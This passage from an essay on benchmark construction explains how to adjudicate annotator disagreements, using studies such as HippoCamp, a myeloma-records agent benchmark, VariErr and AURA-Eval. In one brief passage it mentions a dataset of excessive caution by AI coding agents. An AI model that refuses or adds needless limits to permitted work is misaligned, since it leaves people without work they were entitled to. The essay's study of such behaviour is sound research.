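In Im's study, two annotators used such a discussion to settle 80 disputed labels on 62 runs. The final set contained 37 non-compliant runs. Both annotators had independently labeled 13 of these as non-compliant, so the other 24 labels must have come from the discussion, assuming the annotators kept the labels they already agreed on. One annotator was Im, who had also built one of the scoring methods under test. The other was a colleague from the same company who had no part in designing the study.

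Im took two useful precautions. He released the original labels and the reasons for each decision, and he repeated the comparison of scoring methods using only labels on which the annotators had independently agreed. The main results for task correctness and database changes stayed the same. The order of the methods changed for policy compliance, and Im doesn't rank them there. Even so, a third person without a stake in the results would have been a better choice to adjudicate 80 labels.

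The decision on a dispute may depend on who adjudicates it. When Cecil and Freedman gave some passages to two adjudicators, pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of them and pairs of fact-checkers on 67%. Builders can measure agreement on their own project by having a second adjudicator independently decide a sample of disputes.

### What the adjudicator sees

The adjudicator should work from the same records as the annotators. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, the haematologist used the same interface and the same cutoff date, after which records may not be used to answer an item. Without the cutoff, the adjudicator could use a later test result to choose an answer that nobody could have known at the time.

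The haematologist saw both answers side by side, with the annotators' evidence and comments. This saves time because the adjudicator can go straight to the disputed passages. But it also frames the decision as a choice between two answers, and a confident comment may sway the adjudicator more than it should.

Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators judged each passage before seeing any comments. They could report a major error, a minor error or no error, or say that they would need to do research. They reported a major error in 35% of these first judgements and said they needed research in 12%. After they read comments from the annotators and the LLM judge, some who had found no error reported one.

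The comments may have pointed out real errors or persuaded experts of false ones, a risk Cecil and Freedman acknowledge. The form also asked for a second judgement only from experts who had answered "no error" or "needs research". Others could go back and change their answers, but nothing prompted them to, so the comments were more likely to add "error" judgements than remove them. Asking everyone for a second judgement would avoid this imbalance.

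For an explicit fact, such as a notice period, the adjudicator can reasonably see both evidence links from the start, because they can open the documents and check which one applies. When the answer requires more judgement, having the adjudicator answer first is worth the extra time. In either case, the adjudicator doesn't need to know who gave which label or how any agent answered.

### Possible decisions

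An adjudicator who can only pick one of the existing labels will sometimes have to pick a wrong one. The myeloma haematologist could choose either annotator's answer, give a different one, or decline to answer, in which case the item was excluded. Yang and colleagues also let the team revise an item's evidence links or question wording if the files are ambiguous.

| Decision | When it fits | What should follow |
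|---|---|---|
| Adopt an existing label | The source supports it | Write down why the other label is wrong |
| Give a new answer | The source supports neither label | Ask another person to check it |
| Correct the evidence link | The answer is right but the passage doesn't support it | Check other items that use the passage |
| Reword the question | The question can be read in two ways | Collect new labels |
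| Exclude the item | The source cannot settle the answer | Keep the item and the reason on file |

Rewording a question to make it clearer can remove the difficulty it was meant to test. Suppose the builder changes the lease question to "How many days' notice must the tenant give under the amendment?" Everyone will agree on 30, but the item no longer tests whether an agent notices the amendment. Adding a date instead would make clear which period the question covers without revealing where to look. Either way, the reworded question needs new labels, because the old ones were given for different wording. HippoCamp's protocol doesn't mention this step.

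Excluding unresolved items avoids gold labels that nobody can defend, but it can also make the benchmark easier by removing its hardest items. Earlier in their project, Luo and colleagues had two experts review 6,078 possible examples of excessive caution from real coding sessions. They removed 504, including those on which the experts couldn't reach full consensus. That is reasonable when collecting clear examples, but in a test set the same rule would remove borderline cases that agents will encounter in practice.

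Im allowed the annotators to leave a dispute unresolved, but they never did. Another pair would probably not have settled all 31 policy disputes the same way, given how little these annotators had agreed on policy violations.

During that discussion, they also added a rule that the agent must still carry out a change if the customer has fully confirmed it and then ends the conversation. They applied the rule to all seven runs it covered and gave a written reason for each. When an adjudicator adds a rule, somebody should also search the undisputed items for cases it covers. Otherwise, two identical runs may get different gold labels because annotators disagreed about only one of them.

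### The adjudication record

The written reason should let a stranger check the decision. "Annotator C is correct" doesn't do that. A useful reason identifies the passage that settles the question and explains why the rejected answer fails. Here is a record for the invented lease item:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Lease-017, version 1 |
| Question | How many days' notice must the tenant give before moving out? |
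| Cutoff date | 31 March 2026 |
| Raw label, annotator A | 60; lease, page 4, clause 9 |
| Raw label, annotator B | 60; lease, page 4, clause 9 |
| Raw label, annotator C | 30; amendment, page 1, clause 2 |
| Why it was referred | Labels differ |
| Adjudicator | D, who did not label this item |
| Answer before seeing the labels | 30 |
| Documents opened | Lease, amendment, all correspondence up to the cutoff date |
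| Decision | Adopt C's label |
| Gold label | 30 days |
| Evidence links | Amendment, page 1, clause 2; signatures, page 2 |
| Reason | Clause 2 replaces clause 9 of the lease for notice given by the tenant. Both parties signed. No later document changes the period. A and B cited only the original clause. |
| Change to guideline | None |
| Time taken | 8 minutes |

The builder keeps the raw labels in the record even though the gold label replaces them for scoring. Other researchers need them to recalculate agreement, see what a majority vote would have chosen, or repeat an analysis without the disputed items, as Im did.

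A field for the type of disagreement can also help. The myeloma project sorted its adjudicated disagreements into five categories, one of which covered errors and omissions too small to alter a clinical decision. A builder can count the disagreements in each category to see whether to improve the guideline, the questions or the annotators' training.

### Checks before release

In HippoCamp, an adjudicated item still has to meet five acceptance criteria. The files must fully support the answer, and a third party who has only those files must be able to understand the question. The question must also be something the user might plausibly ask, require more than looking up a file name, and reveal no private information. Yang and colleagues accept items that meet the criteria, revise those with fixable problems such as unclear wording, and reject those with serious problems such as invented evidence.

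Software then checks that every linked file exists, that page numbers and timestamps fall within the file, and that references to evidence point to something that exists. It also searches for near-duplicate questions and for names, email addresses and other identifying details. These checks take little effort and catch errors that people overlook, such as a link to page 12 of a ten-page document. They don't test whether the passage supports the answer. The lease item with a gold label of 60 would pass, because clause 9 exists and does say 60 days.

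People therefore audit a further sample, drawn from different users, question types, file types and levels of difficulty. If they find a problem, they correct the item and save it as a new version so others can trace the change. Version numbers also matter when comparing scores, because two agents tested on different versions may have been scored against different gold labels.

HippoCamp's protocol covers more steps than Im's, but the paper gives much less evidence of how well it worked. Yang and colleagues describe a sample for measuring agreement that covers all three user profiles and both kinds of question. In their section on agreement and quality control, however, they don't report an agreement rate or kappa, how many items went to adjudication, how many decisions changed a label or what the final audit found. Without these figures, readers can copy the procedure but can't estimate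 how many errors it removed.

### The cost of 500 items

The working time for labelling and adjudication is:

hours = *N*(*ka* + *dt*) / 60

*N* is the number of items, *k* the number of annotators, *a* the minutes each annotator spends on an item, *d* the share of items in dispute, and *t* the minutes of work per dispute.

At Jung and colleagues' six minutes per statement, two annotators need a combined 100 hours to label 500 items. Their doctors disagreed on about 24% of statements across the two tasks, so 125 disputes is a reasonable estimate. Jung and colleagues don't report how long the third doctor took, so the table uses an assumed ten minutes per dispute, including the written reason. The prices use Cecil and Freedman's hourly rates for doctors ($130) and fact-checkers ($30).

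| Procedure for 500 items | Hours | Cost at $130 an hour | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, third vote on disputes | 112.5 | $14,625 | $3,375 |
| Two annotators, third person adjudicates | 120.8 | $15,708 | $3,625 |
| Two annotators settle disputes together | 141.7 | $18,417 | $4,250 |
| Three annotators label everything, majority vote | 150.0 | $19,500 | $4,500 |
| Two annotators, third person reviews every item | 183.3 | $23,833 | $5,500 |

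Adjudication by a third person costs about 7% more than asking that person for a quick tie-breaking vote. It is cheaper than having three people label everything until the average dispute takes 24 minutes. Most of the money goes on the first pass, so a builder saves little by skipping the written reasons.

A project can also have fact-checkers label all 500 items and a doctor adjudicate the 125 disputes. This costs $5,708, a little over a third of the cost of using doctors throughout. But if two fact-checkers make the same medical mistake on an item, the doctor never sees it.

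The number of disputes can be much higher when an item has several labels. Im's annotators disagreed on 22% of individual labels but on at least one label in 52% of runs. At that rate, about 258 of the 500 items would need adjudication, which at ten minutes each would take 43 hours instead of 21. Adding an LLM judge's flags could double the number of reviews again. The estimates leave out training, meetings and the final audit. Six minutes may also be far too little for a question whose answer is spread over years of records.

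## Telling a mistake from an ambiguous source

The reason annotators disagreed determines whether an adjudicator should correct the label, reword the question or exclude the item. A two-to-one split looks the same in the raw labels whether one annotator misread a date or the question has two correct answers. The adjudicator can work through a list of checks to find the cause.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
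|---|---|---|
| Somebody slipped or missed evidence | The annotator changes the answer after seeing the passage | Correct the label |
| The instructions leave the case open | Annotators agree on the facts but apply different rules | Amend the rule and relabel every item it covers |
| The question has two readings | Everyone gives the same answers once each reading is written out | Reword the question, or accept both answers |
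| The source doesn't contain the answer | Nobody can point to a passage that supports one | Make "not stated" the gold label, or exclude the item |
| The source contradicts itself | Two passages disagree about the same fact, and nothing shows which one applies | Require the agent to report the conflict, or exclude the item |
| Informed people still differ | Annotators know the evidence and the rule, and keep their answers | Keep the distribution of labels |

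The order matters because the later causes are easy to diagnose too soon. For example, two people who seem to interpret the evidence differently may have read different documents. An item can also have several problems, so the adjudicator should start again from the first cause after any change.

### Slips and missed evidence

The simplest check is to show all the annotators the passages the others relied on and ask them to judge again. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this on 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a short explanation for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error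 if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second sentence false because the text gave a price of 5 or 6 cents. That is only the lowest price, and the annotator rejected their own explanation on rereading it. But two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a vote on whether the label was a mistake would have been a tie.

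The annotators had originally given 878 distinct labels across the 500 items. By this definition, 129 of them, or 15%, were errors. The remaining 749 still averaged 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement did not come from errors. These proportions don't apply to ordinary datasets, because the items came from a collection of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

A label's unpopularity was a weak sign of error. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowd workers. Of the 100 labels those workers chose least often, 35 were errors, and at least one annotator still considered the other 65 valid. Ranking labels by how rarely the other three annotators accepted their explanations worked better, with 47 errors in the top 100. A random 100 would have contained about 15 errors.

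People asked to check their own labels can make the same mistake twice. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead required at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation, only 642 labels survived. The labels removed by this stricter test could be repeated errors or valid minority readings, and it's impossible to tell which from the judgements alone. An adjudicator with a folder of documents is better placed to tell, because they can check whether a date was misread, however many people accepted it.

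The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first. A dataset builder can save most of that time by asking for second judgements only on disputed items.

### Gaps in the instructions

Sometimes annotators cite the same passage, describe the same events and still choose different labels. Im's annotators did this when they disagreed about whether an agent that repairs its own mistake has followed the policy. Somebody has to decide what the label means in such a case, because rereading won't settle it.

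*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a workflow built around this distinction. Its annotation tool measures an item's ambiguity separately from disagreement between people. When disagreement is the main source of uncertainty, participants explain their criteria and write a guideline for similar cases. More ambiguous items get additional context.

A guideline can also create agreement without improving the labels. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes a project whose instructions told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital. Under the rule, this counted as placing Lewinsky in the capital, although one clear reading is that she was somewhere else. Annotators who follow such a rule will agree with each other, but a system that reads the sentence normally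 will be marked wrong.

In an agent dataset, giving the agent the new rule too removes much of this problem. If only the annotators have the rule, the agent must guess a convention, as it had to when a gold label gave a growth rate as a percentage and the task never mentioned percentages. If the rule would give away the answer, the builder should instead accept any answer that is reasonable without the rule.

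### A question with two readings

In an invented example, a folder holds a maintenance contract that a building owner and a contractor signed on 12 March 2025. It also holds an email from 20 March in which the owner thanks the contractor for agreeing to the terms by phone on 3 March. The item is about the contract, and the question is "When was it agreed?" Annotators A and B answer 12 March and link to the signature page. Annotator C answers 3 March and links to the email.

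A majority vote makes 12 March the gold label. An agent that answers 3 March and cites the email gets no credit. The gold label looks correct to anyone who checks it against the signature page. The only trace of the problem is C's raw label, if the builder has kept it.

An adjudicator first checks whether an annotator missed evidence. According to the log, B never opened the email. But all three annotators keep their answers after reading both documents, so the unread email doesn't explain the disagreement.

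The next step is to check the instructions. The guideline contains a rule that a signed document outranks an informal message if the two conflict, but the rule doesn't cover this item. The documents don't conflict, because the parties could have agreed by phone on 3 March and signed nine days later. Applying the rule anyway would settle the item as 12 March, the vote's answer, without a valid reason.

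The adjudicator then writes out the two readings and asks each annotator to answer both. Everyone gives 12 March as the date of signing and 3 March as the date of the phone agreement. The disagreement has disappeared, so it came from the question. The builder can replace the item with either or both of these:

| | Question | Gold label | Evidence link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When was it agreed? | 12 March 2025, by vote | Contract, signature page |
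| Revised item 1 | On what date did both parties sign the maintenance contract? | 12 March 2025 | Contract, signature page |
| Revised item 2 | According to the owner, on what date did the parties agree the terms by phone? | 3 March 2025 | Email of 20 March |

The last question includes "according to the owner" because the email is only one party's account of the call. Even if the contractor had sent another email giving 4 March, the question would still have one correct answer.

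The builder has good reason to keep the vague question, since people do ask their assistants things like "When was it agreed?" The builder could accept either date as long as the agent says what happened on it, or give full credit only for an answer that mentions both. Unlike the revised items, the vague question tests whether an agent notices the ambiguity. But a program can no longer score the item by comparing the agent's date with a single gold date, so the builder needs a written rubric and a person or an LLM judge to apply it.

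A few such items can affect a comparison. Suppose 20 of 500 questions have this problem, and the majority of annotators chose the date of signing each time. An agent that habitually reports signing dates could then score four percentage points higher than an equally capable agent that reports when people first agreed.

### Missing and conflicting evidence

If the source material doesn't contain the answer, annotators may fill the gap with what they know or consider likely. Asking them for the exact passage usually exposes this. Experts do it too. Aroyo and Welty showed people a sentence about a doctor who identified "the relationship between" haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as saying that one causes the other, because they knew this was true. Crowd workers generally read the sentence more literally and didn't mark a relation. A senior adjudicator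 could therefore side with the experts and produce a gold label that the text doesn't support.

An item whose answer isn't in the files can still test whether an agent invents one, if the gold label is "the files do not state this". Before using that label, somebody has to search the whole folder, because the annotators may have missed the relevant passage. If the builder adds a missing document instead, the agent must get it too, and the annotators must relabel the item.

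Sources contradict each other less often than they seem to. Two dates in two documents may describe different events, as in the maintenance contract, or one document may replace the other, as the lease amendment did. But suppose two surveyors measured the same flat on the same day and reported floor areas of 71 and 74 square metres. If nothing in the files shows which survey is right, a vote would pick the report that more annotators trusted. Accepting either number would give credit to an agent that opened only one report. A better gold answer includes both figures and a statement that they conflict.

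### When informed people still differ

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when discussion can settle a case and when it can't. They chose one fairly subjective task, deciding whether a text is sarcastic, and one with objective answers, deciding whether a text expresses a particular relation. The study had four stages, which started an hour apart:

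1. Crowd workers each classified ten texts alone, highlighted their evidence and gave their confidence. They also predicted how much others would disagree and, if they expected disagreement, why.
2. Software put them into groups of three with exactly one dissenter on each disputed text. Under pseudonyms, each person had to explain their label in a text chat.
3. They discussed the case again, and then each person privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".
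4. They saw one another's final choices and wrote about why the disagreement had or hadn't ended.

Workers chose the reasons for disagreement from six options, or wrote their own. Four of the options match checks in the table at the start of this section: a fuzzy definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, and details that are easy to miss. The fifth was that the case depends on personal taste, and the sixth was that someone with more expertise might see something the worker couldn't. In that last case, the remedy is to find a specialist before deciding whether the source is ambiguous. A builder could add the same list to an annotation form with little effort, so that the adjudicator starts with a guess about the cause.

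Whether a group resolved its disagreement depended partly on the initial split and the reasons for it, and partly on how much and how well the group discussed the case. Deliberation could also make the answers more accurate. A case marked "irresolvable" may therefore only have needed more discussion. Annotators may also agree because one of them gave in, a risk that Schaekermann and colleagues reduced by collecting the final answers privately and not requiring a joint decision. Both precautions would suit adjudication meetings, where annotators usually settle on one label in front of each other.

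A builder can also look for patterns across a whole dataset. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models the second round of VariErr, in which annotators judged each other's explanations. It estimates how much the chance of an explanation being accepted varied with the item, the person who wrote the explanation, the person who judged it, and the pairing of the two.

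If most of the variation in labels comes from the items, annotators are probably trying to measure the same thing and some items are hard. A single gold label is then defensible, and the builder should spend money on clearer items and instructions. If the variation comes from stable differences between annotators, the builder should collect more information about them and preserve their disagreement.

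| Source of variation | Estimated variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Writer | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the second description better, but these figures only partly support that. Their profile for individual truths has much more variation from writers and pairings than from items, whereas VariErr has less. The largest component shows that some judges accepted explanations more readily than others, which could reflect strictness rather than a different understanding of the sentences. It is also based on only four people. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators might keep agreeing because they share a shortcut or the same training, so the pattern does not prove that two conflicting labels are both valid.

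The method is still useful for deciding where to look. If one annotator accounts for most disputes, the builder should talk to that person before rewriting 50 questions. Even with a single round of labels, the builder can roughly separate differences among items from differences among annotators, but can't tell a person's settled interpretation from a moment of inattention.

### What excluding items costs

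*AURA-Eval*, the benchmark of how agents act under risk, shows how different causes can lead to the same remedy. To check its LLM judges, the project had three people label each of 251 sampled agent responses on a single question, and it kept 243 of the responses.

| Question | Kept | Unanimous | Two to one | All different | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the agent recognise the risk? (four levels) | 82 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 1 |
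| What kind of action did it take? (six categories) | 77 | 54 | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Was the action safe? (yes or no) | 84 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 243 | 165 | 67 | 11 | 8 |

The "all different" column is zero for safety because three people can't give three different answers to a yes/no question. The unanimous column is more informative, since it shows that annotators all agreed on 83% of the safety labels but only half of the labels for recognising risk.

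Four of the eight dropped samples came from scenarios without a clear user request. The project also removed those scenarios, and others with the same problem, from the benchmark. Its final filter for malformed or underspecified requests removed 40 of 1,289 candidate items. The other four dropped samples had clear requests but several defensible labels. Three of them were ambiguous about the kind of action, and one about recognising risk.

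The project could have kept samples from both groups instead of excluding them. Some of the scenarios with unclear requests might have made good tests, because an agent can respond by asking what the user wants, and the benchmark already has a category for that. For samples with several defensible labels, the project could have accepted any of those labels. For example, one message can ask a user for both missing information and approval, which are separate categories.

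Dropping the samples also affected the reported agreement. Pairs of annotators agreed 77.1% of the time on the 243 kept samples. If the annotators split on all eight dropped samples, including them would lower the figure to about 75% or 76%. For the kind of action, where seven of 84 samples were dropped, agreement would fall from 78% to between 72% and 75%. The changes are small because the project dropped few samples. It also stored its reviewers' final labels separately from the annotators' labels, so settling a dispute didn't raise the agreement figure.

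The effect grows as more items are excluded. Suppose two annotators agree on 400 of 500 items, and the builder discards 40 of the 100 disputed ones. This alone raises agreement from 80% to 87%. If an agent matches the gold label on 90% of the undisputed items and half of the disputed ones, including half of those discarded, the same exclusions raise its score from 82% to 84.8%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, give the effect on agreement as one reason to exclude ambiguous posts. Their dataset labels posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, by what each post is about and whether the writer supports it, opposes it or is neutral. Three people, including a senior reviewer, handle disagreements. They drop a post if its ambiguity can't be resolved, which "prevents difficult cases from artificially lowering IAA" (inter-annotator agreement). But lower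 agreement on difficult cases is not artificial, since the statistic is meant to measure it.

Li and colleagues removed 36,379 of their 107,310 posts, about a third, during cleaning because the posts contradicted themselves, were ambiguous or lacked a clear target. That total combines automatic filtering with human decisions, so it doesn't show how many posts the adjudicators discarded. The reported kappa of 0.82 covers all 107,310 posts, so it doesn't show whether removing posts raised agreement.

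Better evidence suggests that exclusion could make this benchmark easier. Annotators agreed less on posts with several targets (kappa 0.78) than on posts with one (0.85). A fine-tuned model also did worse on posts with more targets, scoring 69.1 on identifying the target of single-target posts and 53.6 on posts with more than three. If posts that divide people are also hard for models, removing them raises scores. The filter was also biased because it kept a post only if at least two of three language models gave it the same label, and Li and colleagues later tested those three models on the resulting benchmark.

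Some items have to be excluded, because we learn nothing about an agent from a question nobody can answer. Dataset builders can limit the harm from excluding items by reporting annotator agreement before exclusion, counting the excluded items by cause, and releasing them as a separate file. Other researchers can then check whether "ambiguous" meant unanswerable or only difficult.

### The case for keeping disagreement

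Some researchers object to giving every item a single label. Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement is often information about the item. They compare two sentences that mention antibiotics and typhus. One states that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, and every annotator marked the relation "treats". The other reports that, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" because the sentence only implies a relation. A majority vote would give each sentence one label, with no record that annotators disagreed about the second.

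Their alternative, crowd truth, stores the number of people who chose each label. In their experiments on medical sentences, the overall pattern of labels settled at about 15 annotators per sentence. The counts can also reveal a bad set of categories. In one experiment the most popular choice was "other", which showed that the list of relations didn't suit the sentences.

Plank named this kind of disagreement "human label variation" in 2022, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues use the term for different labels that people give for valid reasons. Their results support keeping such variation but also show the danger of keeping every label, since 15% of the labels no longer had the support of anyone who had given them.

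Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a more political version of the objection in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. They argue that treating disagreement as noise hides real differences in experience. For example, annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and men's ratings of street safety miss risks that women experience. A vote among a mostly male group would record a street with those risks as safe, and Dawid and Skene's method could then rate the women as unreliable.

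Munir and colleagues also question what agreement means when annotators depend on the work. People who fear losing pay may give the label they think the client wants, and people who check a model's suggestions tend to accept plausible ones. Both habits raise agreement without improving the labels, which is a reason to ask who the annotators are before counting their votes. The review can't be used to estimate how often a dissenting annotator is right, because Munir and colleagues interpret themes in literature they selected partly because it discusses these problems.

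Keeping the distribution changes how a benchmark works. One option is to give a system credit equal to the share of annotators who chose its answer. If 14 of 20 people call a message rude and six call it acceptable, "rude" earns 0.7 and "acceptable" earns 0.3. A perfect score is then impossible. Applied to the 243 AURA-Eval samples, even a judge that always gave the most popular label would score only

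(165 × 1 + 67 × 2/3 + 11 × 1/3) / 243 ≈ 0.878

A builder who uses this method should publish that ceiling next to the scores. With only three annotators, these shares are a very rough estimate of the distribution and wouldn't mean much for any single sample.

### When an agent task needs one answer

The main reply to this view is that many agent tasks end in something a program can check. After an agent handles a cancellation request, the reservation is either active or cancelled, even if only 70% of annotators would have allowed the cancellation. A company that uses the agent has to choose a policy, and the benchmark has to test whether the agent follows it. Munir and colleagues faced the same constraint when they had to include or exclude each paper for their review. They required two of three reviewers to agree on including a paper and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

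Aroyo and Welty also go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their examples are about what sentences mean, but whether a tenant and a landlord both signed an amendment doesn't depend on how many annotators noticed the signatures.

However, the source material may support more than one decision even when a task requires one. If an airline's policy lets an agent either refund a customer or issue a voucher, the builder should accept both end states. If the policy is unclear about whether the customer qualifies at all, the builder can amend it, give the agent the amended version and accept only one end state. If the builder instead chose an end state by vote and left the policy unclear, the task would test whether the agent shares the annotators' guess.

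Preserving disagreement makes more sense when the label is a reaction or an evaluation, such as whether a reply is rude, a joke is offensive or a warning is excessive, because the range of informed opinion is part of what the builder wants to measure. A builder can use both approaches on the same recorded run, requiring one correct database state for the cancellation while keeping all 20 ratings of how politely the agent refused.

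## Why long records produce different disagreements

Most of the disputes so far have involved only one or two documents. When annotators disagree about a notice period, an adjudicator can find the answer in the lease and the amendment. No single passage answers a question about somebody's habits. Annotators have to infer the answer from many records, each of which fits more than one answer, so they can read every record correctly and still disagree.

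### Facts and profiles in HippoCamp

Yang and colleagues divide HippoCamp's 581 questions into these two kinds. Factual-retention questions ask for something stated or shown in specific passages or images in the files. Profiling questions ask for a judgement about the user that usually isn't in any single file. The paper's averages imply that there are about 60 profiling questions, in five types. The last column of the table below suggests what careful annotators could still dispute.

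| Kind of question | Example from HippoCamp | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Factual retention | Which photo meets the Japanese visa rules, which require a white background and no hat? | Whether a photo meets a stated rule |
| Preference | How does the user like portraits retouched, judging by four emails with marked-up photos? | Whether requests about a few photos show a general taste |
| Behavioural pattern | How does the user cope with stress? (Morning runs, except on Wednesdays) | Whether the runs are for stress or for a race |
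| Scheduling policy | What should the user do one afternoon when a networking event clashes with a child's dental appointment? | How far past choices bind this one |
| Past episode | What happened on graduation day, judging by a calendar, photos and notes? | Whether a planned event took place |
| Workflow | How does a legal professional handle language barriers with clients? | Which steps are routine and which happened once |

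The evidence for the morning runs includes running logs, a diary, a voice memo linking missed exercise to stress, messages about legal-aid work taking up Wednesdays, and a half-marathon training plan. An annotator who gives the plan more weight than the diary could reasonably answer that the user runs to prepare for a race.

An invented 20-week log shows how such choices lead to different labels. The training plan lists a run every Wednesday, but the user ran on six of the first eight Wednesdays and one of the last 12. Three annotators are asked whether the user runs on Wednesdays. A counts the whole log, finds runs on seven of 20 Wednesdays and answers "sometimes". B looks at the last 12 weeks and answers "no". C follows the plan and answers "yes". Showing them each other's evidence may not end the dispute, because they agree about what the files contain but chose different periods and gave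 different weight to what the user planned and what the user did.

Yang and colleagues write that disagreements about profiling arise more often from interpreting records over time than from extracting explicit facts. This is plausible, but they report no counts of disputes by task family or cause, and their other results don't show how often people disagreed. Profiling questions average 89.1 on HippoCamp's 100-point difficulty scale and factual ones 53.8, but the scores are calculated from quantities such as the number of files, reasoning steps and days covered. The strongest agent tested, ChatGPT's agent mode, answered 48.3% of profiling questions and 56.8% of factual ones correctly, but an agent can fail on a question that people easily agree on.

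### Agreement among oncologists

Better evidence comes from medicine. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, from April 2026, measured agreement on questions that need increasing amounts of synthesis. The researchers sampled 100 patients from a Munich hospital. Patients had a median of about 50 documents each, and their records spanned a median of 5.5 years. For each patient, two of four oncologists independently answered five questions, and a senior haematologist adjudicated.

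| Level | Example | Questions | Agreement | Kappa | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup in a single record | Is the patient receiving lenalidomide (a myeloma drug) on this date? | 200 | 83.3% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2. Reasoning over time | What was the best documented response to the first treatment? | 200 | 74.6% | 0.60 | 21 |
| 3. Synthesis against criteria | Is the patient fit for a stem-cell transplant, given age, other illnesses and organ function? | 100 | 61.4% | 0.57 | 10 |

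Overall, the oncologists agreed directly on 326 of the 500 questions (65.2%). Another 143 (28.6%) entered the dataset after adjudication, and the researchers excluded 31 (6.2%), nearly all because neither oncologist gave an answer. The agreement rates by level are higher because they cover only 443 questions. They also work out to about 336 agreements, ten more than the 326 counted directly, so the researchers must have treated some answers differently in the two calculations.

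All the excluded questions came from levels 2 and 3, where about one in ten was removed. The final benchmark therefore contains every lookup question but lacks some of the questions that required synthesis.

Agreement fell by 22 points from level 1 to level 3, but differences in interpretation need not explain all of that. Most level 1 questions have a yes or no answer, so two oncologists can easily match by luck. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 46% at level 1 and 10% at level 3. If kappa had stayed at 0.69, agreement at level 3 would still have been only

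0.10 + 0.69 × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.72

Roughly half the fall therefore comes from fewer coincidental matches and half from the lower kappa. The drop in kappa from 0.69 to 0.57 is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the questions as independent, so it could be due to chance.

Complex answers also have more parts that can differ. One level 3 question asks whether a patient meets, fails or has no data for each eligibility criterion for a cell therapy, and then asks for an overall verdict. Suppose there are ten criteria, and two oncologists have an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A builder who compares whole answers would record a lot of disagreement, even if every difference were a small slip.

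Level 1 also tests more than the ability to find explicit facts. One of its questions asks whether the patient has ever had pneumonia. A single report can establish a "yes", but a "no" depends on the whole record, so an oncologist who misses one report can get the answer wrong.

### What the disagreements were about

The haematologist sorted the adjudicated disagreements by type. The numbers of questions below follow from the published percentages.

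| Type of disagreement | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The answers were equivalent | 39.2% | 56 |
| One oncologist made an error or omission that wouldn't alter a clinical decision | 36.4% | 52 |
| The answers implied different clinical decisions | 8.4% | 12 |
| The question or evidence was ambiguous | 7.0% | 10 |
| Only one oncologist answered | 5.6% | 8 |
| Both were right but gave different amounts of detail | 3.5% | 5 |

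The largest group contained no real disagreement. Counting those 56 questions as agreement would raise the direct agreement rate from 65.2% to 76.4%.

A vote over the raw answers would count different wordings of the same answer as competing answers, which can make a wrong answer win. Suppose five oncologists name a patient's drug. Three name the right one, but they write it as "lenalidomide", "Len" and the brand name "Revlimid". The other two both write "thalidomide", which is wrong but wins with two votes.

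Builders can avoid this by converting synonyms to a standard form before counting. That works for drug names, but some answers are equivalent only in certain records. When the myeloma researchers scored AI systems, they treated "never administered" and "not documented" as the same answer about a therapy if the record had no evidence that the patient had ever received it. Someone has to check the record to apply that rule, which is much of the work of adjudication.

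The haematologist classed 52 disagreements as minor errors or omissions and only ten as ambiguity, which casts some doubt on the claim that long records mainly produce disputes about interpretation. Two oncologists who would interpret the same evidence identically may disagree because they found different evidence in a record of 50 documents.

These figures can't settle the matter, because the categories mix causes with consequences. The category "different clinical decisions" describes how much a disagreement matters, but its cause could be a missed report or a difference of judgement. An adjudicator who favours one interpretation may also record the other as an error. The haematologist had drafted the questions and classified the disagreements without a second reviewer. The published shares combine all three levels, so they don't show whether ambiguity was more common in questions that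 required synthesis.

### A second dataset without the same decline

The researchers repeated the procedure on 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records, with two of the same oncologists. Agreement didn't fall as the questions became more complex.

| Level | Munich: agreement (kappa) | MIMIC-IV: agreement (kappa) | MIMIC-IV questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% (0.69) | 75.0% (0.34) | 40 |
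| 2 | 74.6% (0.60) | 81.2% (0.74) | 32 |
| 3 | 61.4% (0.57) | 78.6% (0.73) | 14 |

The myeloma researchers attribute the low kappa at level 1 to the large share of negative answers (72.5%). If both oncologists answered "no" that often, chance agreement would be about 60% and kappa about 0.37, close to the reported 0.34.

The negative answers only partly explain the low kappa at level 1. If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, 75% agreement would still have given a kappa of only 0.50, well below those at the other two levels. Percentage agreement was also lowest at level 1, so the absence of the expected decline isn't an artifact of kappa.

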